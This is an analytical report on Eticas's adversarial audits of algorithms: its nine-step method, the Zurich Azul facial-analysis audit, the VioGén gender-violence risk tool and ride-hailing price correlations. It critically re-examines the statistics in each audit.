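# Eticas and Gemma Galdon-Clavell's adversarial audits of algorithms

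## Who Eticas is and how it audits a system from outside

Eticas is a group of organisations, with roots in Barcelona, that audits algorithms by examining how automated systems treat the people they score, rank, price or identify. Some owners give its auditors access to their systems. When Eticas works without the owner's cooperation, using whatever an outsider can see, it calls the result an adversarial audit. Auditing matters more as governments come to rely on it. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, called auditing the main tool of AI regulation everywhere, and warned that it could become the only one and lose its substance through use.

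### The organisation

Gemma Galdon-Clavell was born in Mataró, near Barcelona, in 1976. She came to auditing from the study of surveillance, on which she wrote her doctorate at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. According to Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*, she founded Eticas in 2012 as a research and development organisation. In November 2022 she co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

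The commercial side of Eticas has gone by several names. The OECD's speaker biography, *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, lists her at the top as president of Eticas Tech, but its text still calls her chief executive of Eticas Consulting, whose flagship product is the "Algorithmic Audit". The current name is Eticas.ai. Mozilla, which gave her an award in 2024, describes it as a venture-backed organisation whose ITACA software automates the analysis and monitoring of AI systems. These look like successive names for one business, though the biographies overlap too much to date the changes.

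On the non-profit side, the Association Eticas Research and Innovation published the group's first auditing guide in 2021 and several adversarial audits after it. The Eticas Foundation now presents that work alongside its own programmes on AI policy and strategic litigation. Eticas says it started its "non-profit venture" and expanded to the United States in 2023. The association was already publishing by then, so the venture is presumably the American foundation, which has charitable status in the United States and asks for tax-deductible donations on the Eticas Foundation web page *Community-led AI Audits*.

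Investors therefore fund Eticas Tech and donors fund Eticas Foundation, while some projects have their own funding. The European Union, for example, co-funded the project under which Eticas audited YouTube and TikTok. The two organizations also share people. Eticas Tech staff wrote the *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, the group's 2023 manual, which the foundation published. The foundation's web page has also quoted two of its audit partners, the Ana Bella Foundation and Taxi Project, under the heading "clients". Who paid for an Eticas audit and what the partner stood to gain both matter in judging its independence.

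### Internal and adversarial audits

In an internal audit, independent auditors rather than employees work with a system's developer or user, who gives them access to data and helps them validate the results. In an adversarial audit, outsiders study a system's effects, and as far as possible its workings, without the owner's cooperation. Eticas also calls the internal audit "second-party" and the adversarial audit "third-party".

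Those numbered labels are confusing because many people call any audit by an independent firm a third-party audit, even one that the audited company orders. Eticas Foundation also uses the term this way in *Invisible No More* (2023), a report on facial recognition, where it urged the insurer Zurich to start regular third-party audits of its own tool. The labels are still in use, though. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits of deployed systems across the Global South in a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms.

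An audit's scope depends on the auditor's access to the system. Internal auditors can follow a system from design to use, while adversarial auditors have to wait until it is running and its effects show. Eticas therefore says that adversarial audits "do not aim to provide a comprehensive, conclusive assessment of the entire system". They are meant to find instances of bias or inefficiency, press developers to deal with them, and help regulators and the public ask the right questions.

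An auditor can lack data even when the audited organisation cooperates fully. *Auditing Algorithms: On Lessons Learned and the Risks of Data Minimization* (Galdon-Clavell, Martín Zamorano, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes an internal audit of REM!X, an app from the Telefónica unit Alpha that recommended activities for users' well-being. The auditors ran five focus groups with developers and studied users' comments in the Google Play store. They could not measure bias directly, because the app recorded no gender, age, race or religion. Its makers were following data minimisation, the rule in European data protection law that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs.

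If an app with equal numbers of men and women recommends an activity to half of its users, it may be recommending it to 50% of each sex, or to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The overall rate is the same, so without a record of gender, the two cases can't be distinguished from the app's logs. The REM!X auditors relied on indirect evidence instead and identified four areas where discrimination remained possible. An outside auditor sometimes has an advantage because it can recruit people whose characteristics it already knows.

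### The nine steps

The 2023 guide divides an adversarial audit into six planning steps and three execution steps. Eticas lets auditors reorder or drop steps as the case requires.

The auditor first chooses a system, weighing the harm it might do against the chances of seeing any part of it. The audit can proceed if at least one of four conditions holds: an outsider can reach part of the system, there is open code or a public record, the auditor can contact the people affected, or someone can observe what goes in or comes out. This is a low bar because it lets an audit start from interviews alone, and Eticas concedes that interviews may not settle whether a system is biased.

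The auditor next studies the context by reviewing the literature and interviewing technical experts and people who know the field, and uses this research to form hypotheses about what might go wrong. The guide lists biases to consider. Aggregation bias, for instance, arises when one model is used for everybody but suits only the dominant group, or no group. Techno-solutionist bias is the failure to ask whether the task needed an algorithm. The third step is to map the stakeholders. The people a system affects are often not the people who use it, as when a personnel officer uses software to screen applicants' CVs.

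The fourth step is to check whether the audit is feasible, practically and legally. The auditor lists every source of data and judges whether together they could answer the question, then checks the country's law and the platform's terms of service. If the auditor finds no lawful point of access, the audit stops, at least for now. The fifth step is to form alliances with affected communities or civil society groups, which may save an audit that would otherwise fail because it had too few participants. Eticas recommends giving partners a contract, credit for their work and, where possible, payment. In the sixth step, the auditor sets the scope, timetable, methods and research questions, and the questions should be written as propositions that evidence can verify.

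Execution starts with data collection. Participants sign a consent form, and the auditor records whom the data leave out. The analysis may involve calculating error rates, testing for statistical significance, and looking for recurring themes in interviews. Finally, the auditor uses the findings to propose measures for the developer and make recommendations to regulators.

In the guide's analysis step, Eticas prompts auditors who detect no bias to ask how they can refine their methodology, but it has no matching question for auditors who do detect bias. An auditor who followed this literally would keep looking until they found something, and with enough groups and measures they usually would. Auditors can avoid this by writing down their hypotheses and tests before collecting data, and by publishing all their results, including those that show no difference.

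### The seven methods

The choice of method depends mostly on what the auditor can get at.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code audit | Code, and ideally training data, that the owner has published or had to disclose in court | How the system works and what its designers intended | Some harms appear only in use; published code may be incomplete; large platforms run many algorithms at once |
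| Scraping | A website or app that answers repeated queries | Patterns in the answers under different conditions, on a large scale | It may break the law or the terms of service; the platform may spot a bot and answer it differently; manual work is slow |
| Sock puppet | A platform where the auditor can open accounts | Whether responses change with a user's apparent traits or behaviour | The same legal and detection problems; invented users lack the cookies that real ones carry |
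| Crowdsourcing | Users who donate their data or install recording software | What real people receive in ordinary use | Volunteers rarely represent all users; the data cannot locate the source of a bias |
| Experimental user audit | Volunteers with the relevant characteristics, and a system open to them | How the system responds to real people who carry out set tasks | Recruitment is hard, so samples are small |
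| Comparative output audit | Predictions and actual outcomes, or a second system or benchmark | Error rates, and how they differ between groups | Owners seldom release the data; errors alone do not reveal the system's impact |
| Ethnographic audit | Contact with the people affected | How people experience the system, and the circumstances that shape its use | Accounts are subjective and few; they may not settle whether the system is biased |

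Much of this list comes from Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014). *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms* describes five designs: the code audit, the noninvasive user audit, scraping, the sock puppet and the crowdsourced audit. Eticas kept code audits, scraping and sock puppets more or less unchanged but names the other two differently. Sandvig and colleagues used "crowdsourced audit" for hiring real people as testers, which is close to what Eticas calls an experimental user audit. Eticas uses "crowdsourcing" for collecting records of people's normal use, which is closer to the noninvasive user audit, in which researchers ask users about their ordinary dealings with a platform.

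The comparative output audit and the ethnographic audit are the additions to the list. Neither technique was new to research, but they allow auditors to examine systems other than websites. A police risk tool has no public page to scrape and no accounts to open, so an outsider has to work from its recorded results and from the people it has assessed. Eticas did this with VioGén, Spain's tool for assessing the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Eticas also advises auditors to pair a method for observing the system with one for observing its effects on people, or at least to add a literature review and expert interviews.

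### A worked case: Zurich's Azul

Azul is a virtual assistant from the insurer's Spanish arm, Zurich Seguros. It uses a webcam to estimate a customer's age, smoking status and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), then gives an indicative price for life insurance. Earlier audits had found that facial analysis performed worse on women and people of colour. Eticas wanted to know how facial analysis performed on people whose disability is visible in their face, and chose to study people with Down syndrome.

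The feasibility step went badly at first. Zurich disclosed nothing about its models, so Eticas had no code to read. Azul needs a live person at the camera, which ruled out scraping and sock puppets. Eticas also judged a comparative output audit unfeasible. The remaining methods involved people with Down syndrome, and Eticas could hardly reach them without the help of an organisation they trusted. It therefore ran a pilot on pictures from the internet, partly to have something to show such an organisation.

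The pilot ran DeepFace, an open-source package for analysing faces, on 60 images of people with Down syndrome and 60 of famous people without it. In the guide, Eticas describes the results as clearly and significantly worse for people with Down syndrome on every measure. The figures it later published support this claim for gender, but hardly at all for the other measures. DeepFace correctly identified the gender of all 30 men in each set, but of only 13 of the 30 women with Down syndrome, compared with 24 of the 30 without. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. DeepFace identified emotion correctly in 34 images in one set and 35 in the other. Its mean error in age was 10.6 years against 9.2, but the sets covered different age ranges, 4 to 57 in one and 17 to 73 in the other, and DeepFace estimated most ages in both at between about 26 and 34.

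Even the gender result has two further problems. Eticas reports 97.4% accuracy on the comparison set, but 54 correct answers out of 60 is 90%. The higher figure matches the general accuracy that the report quotes for the DeepFace model. The comparison faces also belonged to celebrities, and DeepFace's gender model was trained on photographs of celebrities, which may have included some of the same people.

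The pilot did win Eticas a partner. Cedown Jerez, an association for people with Down syndrome, helped recruit 20 participants with the condition, and Eticas compared them with 20 people without it in an experimental user audit. Both groups ranged in age from 19 to 32, but they matched less well on smoking and body mass index (BMI). The group with Down syndrome had one smoker and BMIs of up to 37.9, while the comparison group had eight smokers and no BMI above 27.6.

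Eticas Foundation found that Azul was less accurate for participants with Down syndrome in estimating both age and BMI. The mean error in age was 7.19 years for them and 4.45 years for the others. For BMI, the mean errors were 3.82 and 2.98 points. The foundation prints the age errors as percentages, and repeats them as headline figures in its public summary, *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities*, but they are in years.

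Eticas reports no significance test, and it is uncertain whether the difference would hold up in a larger sample. By a rough calculation, two groups of 20 would have to differ by about 3.2 years to pass the usual 5% threshold, and these groups differed by less. The calculation assumes that the size of the errors had a standard deviation of five years within each group, which is plausible given the spread.

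A worse problem is that Eticas seems to have reversed the direction of some errors. It concludes that Azul tends to overestimate the age of people with Down syndrome, which could raise their premiums, and reports deviations from −14 to +21 years. But Azul's highest estimate for this group was 39 and its youngest member was 19, so no overestimate could exceed 20 years, and the +21 must be an underestimate. In the comparison group, where deviations range from −9 to +18, the same check shows that +18 must be an overestimate. Eticas seems to have subtracted in opposite directions for the two groups, and its claim about inflated premiums may result from that error. There is a similar problem with BMI, where Eticas cites a man with a BMI of 37.9 as an example of overestimation, although Azul's estimate of 30.4 was too low.

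The audit also did not establish whether the insurance quotes were biased, which it was designed to do. Participants took a screenshot of the price they received, but the report does not compare prices between the groups. Azul also asks customers to confirm its estimates before it shows a price, so a wrong guess can affect the price only if the customer does not correct it.

The better-supported findings are narrower. Azul's age estimates were often far off for everyone, and it estimated that one 23-year-old woman was 5. Its consent procedure also looks weak, and this finding doesn't depend on statistics. Clicking a button marked "More Information" counted as the customer's agreement to have their face processed, but European law requires consent to be specific, informed and unambiguous.

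### Community-led audits

More recently the foundation has presented its outside audits as "community-led". Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum explain why in *Community-led AI Audits*, a paper from about January 2025. Auditors test the hypotheses they think of, while people who live with a system notice other things. Leaving audits to individual users, as in the bounty schemes that some technology companies run, puts the burden on people who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. Eticas wants auditors and the community to work together, with the community helping to choose the system, frame the questions and interpret the results.

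The nine steps and seven methods of 2023 all reappear, each now with a role for the community. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank the methods by how much participation they allow, from the experimental user audit at the top to scraping and code audits at the bottom, where community members only advise and observe. They recommend a third phase after the audit for action, such as a lawsuit or a campaign, and want auditors to fit the audit's scope to that action from the start. They also point out that Europeans can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, which gives a group of volunteers access that the auditor lacks.

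That third phase makes an audit more useful to the people it concerns. It also gives the auditor a stake in the findings, which is another reason to settle the tests in advance and let others rerun them. Eticas has gone some way towards letting others do so. According to Eticas Foundation's *Community-Led AI Audits*, it publishes the data from these audits on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Eticas also applied the label retrospectively. The same web page lists seven published community-led audits, including those of VioGén, Azul, YouTube, TikTok and the ride-hailing apps, which Eticas had earlier presented as adversarial. The new name fits some of them reasonably well, such as the VioGén audit, in which survivors of violence and a foundation that represents them had a real part. The TikTok audit relied on nine accounts run by a bot, which leaves a community little to do by the 2025 ranking.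 The description of the Azul audit's method has changed too. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call it crowdsourcing, but the participants carried out a set task, which makes it an experimental user audit by Eticas's own definitions.

The strongest argument for involving a community in an audit comes from a study that was still unfinished in January 2025. Eticas wanted to find out whether ride-hailing apps charge more or provide worse service in Roma settlements in Spain. Official records of the settlements' locations are scarce, partly because many residents have good reason to avoid a government census. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, had compiled the locations itself and shared them with Eticas.

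## Auditing a public risk tool: VioGén

VioGén estimates how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. Spain's Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. Eticas's first published adversarial audit examined VioGén. Eticas later audited another public tool, RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess the risk inmates pose.

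### How VioGén scores a case

When a woman reports a man, a police officer fills in a form by marking 35 risk indicators, such as death threats, the use of weapons and extreme jealousy, as present or not present. The officer relies mainly on the woman's account but can also use witnesses and police databases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version in force from March 2019.

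The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and compares the sum with four thresholds. Juan José López-Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, published the previous version's thresholds in his 2017 doctoral thesis. A sum of up to 9.353 meant "unappreciated" risk, which the press usually calls negligible. Up to 21.886 the risk was low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and above that extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reported that López-Ossorio had declined to disclose the exact formula then in use.

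Since 2019 a second calculation has estimated the risk of homicide. According to Morondo Taramundi's *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (2025), its only results are low and high. If the result is high, the software raises the first score by one level before the officer sees it, and the judge and prosecutor receive an alert.

The developers reported that this homicide scale flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and did not flag 60% of those that did not. But killings are so rare that nearly all the alarms must be false. About 0.03% of the women assessed since 2007 were later killed, according to ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. At the published rates, for every 100,000 women assessed, the scale would flag about 25 of the 30 who were later killed, along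 with about 40,000 others.

The officer has to confirm the final score and may raise it but not lower it. The score determines which measures the police must take and how soon they must reassess the case: within 72 hours at extreme risk, a week at high risk, 30 days at medium and 60 at low. A woman is entitled to police protection if her risk is rated medium or higher. The court also receives the score, but a judge decides separately whether to grant a protection order.

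### From a refused offer to an adversarial audit

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress stepped in. It offered a free and confidential internal audit. Eticas says officials received the idea well but then did nothing. *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (elDiario.es, 2022) reports that ministry sources confirmed the ministry had denied the requests.

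In 2021 Eticas began an external audit of VioGén with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 women who have survived violence. Over seven months they interviewed 31 women who had been assessed with VioGén between 2019 and 2021, surveyed seven lawyers online and spoke to two representatives of the foundation.

Some of the interviews are the most valuable part of the audit. A woman of migrant origin said that officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Officers in another city accepted it, and VioGén gave her a high risk score. Another woman waited 12 hours at the station for a change of shift, to avoid an officer who had called her a liar. A third had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital. Thirty-one interviews can't show how often such things happen, but the first case shows that a woman at high risk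 can leave a police station without a score. An auditor with full access to VioGén's records might have missed this, since a refused complaint probably doesn't appear in them.

### The recall calculation

Eticas took its statistics from a record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, published by the General Council of the Judiciary, the body that governs Spain's courts. Eticas kept the deaths from 2009 to 2019 and removed those in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which left 475. Only 126 of these women had reported the man who later killed them to the police.

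Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that a system identifies. All 126 cases were dangerous, since all ended in a killing. Eticas counted a case as identified if the woman had a protection order and as missed if she did not. Of the women, 55 had an order and 71 did not, so recall was 55 / (55 + 71) = 0.437. Eticas then repeated the calculation for different groups of women. The totals vary a little because the record lacks some details.

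| Women killed after reporting | With a protection order | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 126 | 0.437 |
| With children | 48 | 100 | 0.480 |
| Without children | 6 | 21 | 0.286 |
| Spanish | 34 | 80 | 0.425 |
| Other nationalities | 21 | 46 | 0.457 |
| Aged 54 or under | 50 | 111 | 0.450 |
| Aged 55 or over | 5 | 14 | 0.357 |

Eticas's headline finding is a 44% difference in recall between women with and without children. The absolute difference is 0.480 − 0.286 = 0.194, or about 19 percentage points. Eticas divided this by the overall recall of 0.437 to get 44%. A relative measure is valid, but most readers would take the figure to mean a gap of 44 percentage points.

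Eticas calls the difference significant without reporting a significance test. A chi-square test on these counts gives a value of about 2.65 and a p-value of about 0.10, so a gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten if having children made no difference. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, and Eticas made five such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. If three more of the 21 childless women had received an order, the gap would have shrunk to five points.

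Eticas also counted women with under-age children separately. Combining its two counts gives a recall of 30/68 (0.44) for these women and 18/32 (0.56) for women whose children were all adults. If police or courts had been responding to children in need of protection, one would expect recall to be higher for the women with under-age children.

### A protection order is not a risk score

The main problem, more than the small sample, is that the judicial record Eticas used does not include the women's VioGén scores. The record shows whether each woman had a protection order, and Eticas inferred the scores from that. Eticas describes the 71 women without an order as women whom VioGén had rated at unappreciated or low risk.

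Judges, however, can depart from the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender-violence court, explains in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that an order requires evidence of a crime as well as serious danger. She sometimes grants one to a woman with a negligible or low score, and sometimes sees no danger in a case with a medium or high one. Lina had a medium score when a court refused her an order in early 2025, but Eticas's method would count her as rated low by VioGén. Morondo Taramundi adds that police must keep up the measures that go with the score even when a judge refuses an order, so some of the 71 may have had police protection when they died.

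The two decisions are connected. In 2018 a judge in Castellón cited a low police risk score, among other reasons, for letting a father keep seeing his two daughters, whom he later killed. But the connection is too loose for one decision to be used as a measure of the other. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision, but still concludes that women without children "are systematically assigned a lesser risk score", which the data cannot show. It also notes that none of the 13 predictors in the homicide scale concerns children, which should have made it more doubtful of this conclusion, although nearly all the deaths predate that scale.

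Studying only women who were killed also distorts the results, because women whose lives were saved by an order are missing from the data. If orders protect childless women better, perhaps because these women never have to hand over a child to the man, fewer childless women with orders would be killed. Recall for childless women would then look low even if the courts had treated everyone alike.

The same design can hide a real difference between groups. Recall was about the same for Spanish women and for others, but it measures how many of the women killed had an order, so it could not show whether one group was more likely to be killed. On an academic poster, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues report five times as many killings after a police report among women born abroad as among those born in Spain, presumably in proportion to population.

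Some real scores emerged later in a New York Times article kept in the AI Incident Database. The newspaper found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women (56%) had negligible or low scores, the same as Eticas's share of women without an order. The audit's overall picture may therefore have been about right, though Eticas reached it indirectly. The match does not support the claim about childless women, which depends on individual women's scores.

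Descriptions of the 71 deaths have changed since the audit. Eticas' public summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, dates them to 2003–2021, although the data run from 2009 to 2019 and VioGén did not exist before 2007. In *Spain Uses an Algorithm to Rank Women's Safety, but It Sometimes Fails*, Diss and Wilson (2025) reported that all 71 women had received scores of medium, low or negligible, but Eticas never had a score for any of them.

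### The other headline figures

Eticas says that officers leave the automatic score unchanged in 95% of cases, and concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system. The figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, so it predates both the 2019 form and the version before it. It may still be roughly right. When Diss and Wilson raised it with López-Ossorio, he did not dispute it, and replied that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it. But an unchanged score does not show that the officer failed to think about the case, because the officer has already decided which indicators to mark as present, and that judgement can affect the score.

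The claim that only 1 in 7 women who sought protection in 2021 received it is based on the distribution of risk scores. In Eticas's table, 12.02% of active cases were at medium risk, 0.83% at high and 0.02% at extreme, a total of 12.87%, which is closer to 1 in 8. The table also counts every case open at the time, including older ones that police may since have downgraded, so it does not show what happened to women when they first reported. The share of cases at medium risk or above more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from 5.8% to 12.9%, although Eticas calls the distribution stable.

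Eticas also says that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, so that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chances of protection. This claim goes beyond its source, López-Ossorio's thesis, which lists three criteria for setting the thresholds. One was that the size of each group should be proportionate to the resources for protecting it. Resources therefore shaped the scale, which is fair to criticise. But once the thresholds are set, a woman's score depends on her indicators, and a budget cut would not change it unless someone revised the thresholds.

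The finding that 80% of women reported problems with the questionnaire comes from the 31 interviews. Eticas found all the women through a survivors' charity and says that they do not represent survivors in general. In one passage, however, it presents the 80% as the share of cases with "poor or biased inputs", which interviews could not establish. The public summary also reverses one result, saying that only 35% of the women had been told their risk score, when the audit found that 35% had not been told.

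The complaints are plausible. Women said officers asked them ambiguous questions while they were still in shock, and the lawyers found the form too rigid to allow explanations. Farías Pereira has since argued that stereotypes about victims in criminal law can also influence how police collect the answers.

### The findings that hold up

The most important number in the audit is the 73% of women killed in the areas VioGén covers who had never reported the man. They never had a score, so a better formula could not have helped them. The percentage comes from counts of 347 women who had not reported and 126 who had, and it requires no inference about scores. One passage of the audit wrongly describes the 126 as part of the 347. The share can change a good deal over time. Morondo Taramundi notes that half of the women killed in a wave of murders between December 2022 and January 2023 had reported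 or otherwise alerted the authorities.

The interviews suggest why women do not report violence. Some feared that the father would see the children without the mother present. A migrant without papers can obtain residence if a court confirms the violence, but faces deportation proceedings if it does not. Eticas treats the 73% as a limit on the homicide scale's accuracy. That seems the wrong description, because no scale can assess a woman whom the police have never met. The figure is a good argument for helping women get to the police station safely.

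Eticas was also right that no independent party had evaluated VioGén. The performance figures came largely from the people who built it. López-Ossorio's team, for example, reported an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 in a 2017 study. The AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen case with a new assault above one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Juanjo Medina, an outside criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available, though his opinion does not amount to an audit.

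Access to the data depended on the ministry's goodwill. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) did use VioGén's own records to test an alternative model, but one of its authors, José Luis González-Álvarez, had also co-written several of the developers' studies, so this was hardly independent access.

Galdon-Clavell has sometimes overstated the point about evaluation. She told Diss and Wilson that none of the engineers ever had data on what happened to women after they received a score. But her own audit describes how the developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015, checking until April 2016 whether the men attacked again.

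### Replies and later changes

The ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. This is a fair objection to the 80% figure, but it doesn't address the analysis of the 126 killings, and the ministry had itself refused to share the larger dataset. López-Ossorio made a similar objection to the BBC in 2025, asking how anyone could interpret the system without access to its data. He also feared that an external audit could compromise the women's security and VioGén's procedures. The risk to the women's security is a serious concern, but a confidential audit, which Eticas had offered, is one way to address it.

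The ministry's main defence is that VioGén works. According to government figures reported by The Star, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But laws, courts and policing also changed over those years, and nobody could ethically withhold protection from a control group to isolate the tool's effect. The scores do carry some information. About 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm, compared with 8% of those rated negligible risk, though it is debatable whether 8% is negligible.

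In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul that included personalised protection plans for some victims, as described in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The BBC reported that year that the negligible risk category would soon be removed. Eticas had criticised that category, but victims' organisations had done so earlier, and there is little basis for attributing the decision to the audit.

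The ministry's current system is VioGén 2. In April 2026 Miguel Hernández University in Elche won a public contract to review and improve its instruments, according to Ground News' *The New Viogen-2 System Will Improve Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Violence* (2026). The researchers come from outside the ministry, but because the ministry is their client and their task is to improve the tool, their work is closer to development than to an independent audit.

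By December the ministry was finishing a new risk protocol, with factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported that the next government will have to launch it. Eticas had asked for this kind of learning from failures, though the ministry is still doing it in-house.

Outsiders have made a little progress in getting access to information about VioGén. In November 2026, Spain's Transparency Council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over the record of technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén 2, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). That record would not show how often the scores are wrong, or for whom. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of either version. The system had 106,992 active cases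 by then, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026), which is about 50% more than when Eticas published its audit.

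## Auditing commercial platforms: ride-hailing and social media

Anyone can request fares from a ride-hailing app thousands of times. Eticas and its partners did this with Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain, and Eticas used similar methods on a much smaller scale with YouTube and TikTok. These audits had far better access to outputs than the VioGén audit, since outsiders can't request a VioGén score, but it was difficult to work out what had caused those outputs.

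### The ride-hailing audit and its partners

Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) examines whether the apps' pricing algorithms were in effect fixing prices, whether the apps respected drivers' rights over absence and pay, and whether fares were higher in poorer neighbourhoods.

Eticas had two partners. Observatorio TAS, founded in late 2022, studies the platform economy from the workers' perspective. Eticas describes the other partner, Taxi Project 2.0, as an organisation that aims to improve conditions for workers in the taxi industry, while Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, describes it as an association formed to defend the taxi trade. Taxis compete with the apps, and Taxi Project carried out the pricing part of the audit itself.

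Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* lists a grant of €12,849 to Taxi Project for research to prepare a complaint against the companies. Taxi Project's coordinator, Alberto Tito Álvarez, led the taxi union Élite Taxi Barcelona, which was itself under CNMC investigation at the time for an alleged breach of competition law, according to Brave New Europe's *Spanish study finds Uber, Bolt and Cabify charge customers more*.

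A program collected the fares from the apps, so none of this makes them wrong. An interested partner could more easily influence the choice of analysis and the wording of the conclusions, which are the weakest parts of the pricing audit.

### Do the apps fix prices?

Taxi Project chose eight routes in Madrid and seven in Andalusia, all in the province of Málaga. A program requested a fare from each app on each route every 10 minutes from 11 October 2021 to 11 January 2022. If every request succeeded, the program collected about 13,000 fares per route from each app, or nearly 600,000 in all.

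For each route, the auditors then calculated the correlation between each pair of companies' fares. The correlation coefficient, r, is 1 if two fares always move together in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Eticas calls a correlation of 0.5 or more strong and one of 0.3 to 0.5 moderate.

| Pair | Madrid, from the airport (3 routes) | Madrid, other (5 routes) | Andalusia (7 routes) |
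|---|---|---|---|
| Uber–Bolt | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.56 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Uber–Cabify | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.19 to 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Cabify–Bolt | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The strong correlations are therefore all between one pair of companies, on five routes. Uber and Cabify were moderately correlated on all seven Andalusian routes, and most of the other values are weak. Eticas nevertheless reports a strong correlation between Uber and Cabify, although it never found one by its own scale. It concludes that the three algorithms "are colluding" on some of the most important routes. On its web page *(Un)Fairness in Mobility*, Eticas summarizes this as "5/8 trips show price-fixing on key routes", without mentioning that the evidence from the five routes is only that two companies' fares moved together.

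Fares can move together without any coordination. All three companies say that they raise fares when demand is high, and they serve the same passengers in the same streets. Suppose that each company's fare has one part that follows demand, identical for both, and another part peculiar to the company. If the companies set their fares independently, then

r = D / (D + N)

where D is the variance of the demand part and N the variance of the company's own part. If the two variances are equal, r is 0.5, which Eticas would call strong. The highest value in the audit, 0.66, requires only that demand account for about two-thirds of the variation. The audit ran day and night for three months that included Christmas and New Year, so demand must have varied a great deal.

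Eticas argues against shared demand as the explanation by noting that, at least in some places, Cabify's and Bolt's fares are less closely correlated with each other than either is with Uber's. It infers that both companies are probably coordinating with Uber's prices. But shared demand can produce this pattern too. If Uber's and Bolt's fares each had a correlation of 0.8 with demand, and Cabify's had one of 0.45, independent pricing would give correlations of 0.64 for Uber–Bolt and 0.36 for each of the other pairs. On the route from Atocha station to Calle Orense, the audit found 0.65, 0.36 and 0.36. Cabify's fares also varied least on that route, as expected if it adjusts less to demand. This doesn't prove that the companies acted independently, because a model with one common cause can fit almost any three positive correlations, but it does mean that the pattern isn't enough to distinguish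 coordination from shared demand.

Statistical significance doesn't help either, because with 13,000 observations a correlation of 0.02 would pass the usual 5% test, and fares recorded ten minutes apart are not independent.

A better test would account for regular changes in demand by subtracting from each fare the average for that route at the same hour and on the same day of the week, then correlating what remains across the three companies. Rain, football matches and late flights would still affect all three, so the auditor would also need a measure of demand, such as waiting times.

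The next step would be to check which company changes its fares first. If Uber changed its base fare for reasons of its own and Bolt regularly followed within half an hour, that would be much more informative than a simultaneous correlation, although following a competitor's price is not necessarily illegal. Finally, an auditor would want to know whether fares were higher than competition would allow, perhaps by comparing a city's fares before and after a new app arrived. Correlation can't show this, because two companies that had agreed to keep their fares fixed would show hardly any correlation.

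The fares Taxi Project collected would be enough for the first step and part of the second. Eticas says it publishes the data from audits like this one, so others may be able to try.

### The competition authority's answer

The CNMC had already rejected an allegation of price-fixing by Uber and Cabify. Its *Resolución Expte. S/0637/18 UBER/CABIFY/UNAUTO* (2020) found that the two companies set prices independently and by different methods. Uber's algorithm took account of time, distance and demand, while Cabify charged a fixed rate per kilometre.

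Eticas argued that the question deserved another look. One reason it gave was that a CNMC board member had dissented because the case received too little attention. The dissent supports this argument less than Eticas suggests, because the board member, María Pilar Canedo, considered the inquiry into price-fixing between the platforms adequate. She objected that the CNMC had not examined a possible price agreement among the drivers within each platform, who all charge the price its algorithm sets.

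On 3 May 2024 Taxi Project complained to the CNMC that the three apps were operating as a cartel through their algorithms. The authority decided on 12 March 2025 not to open proceedings. The CNMC's *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2025) gives the reasons and confirms that the audit was in the file, where it takes up 37 pages. Taxi Project relied on the audit for its claim of tacit coordination.

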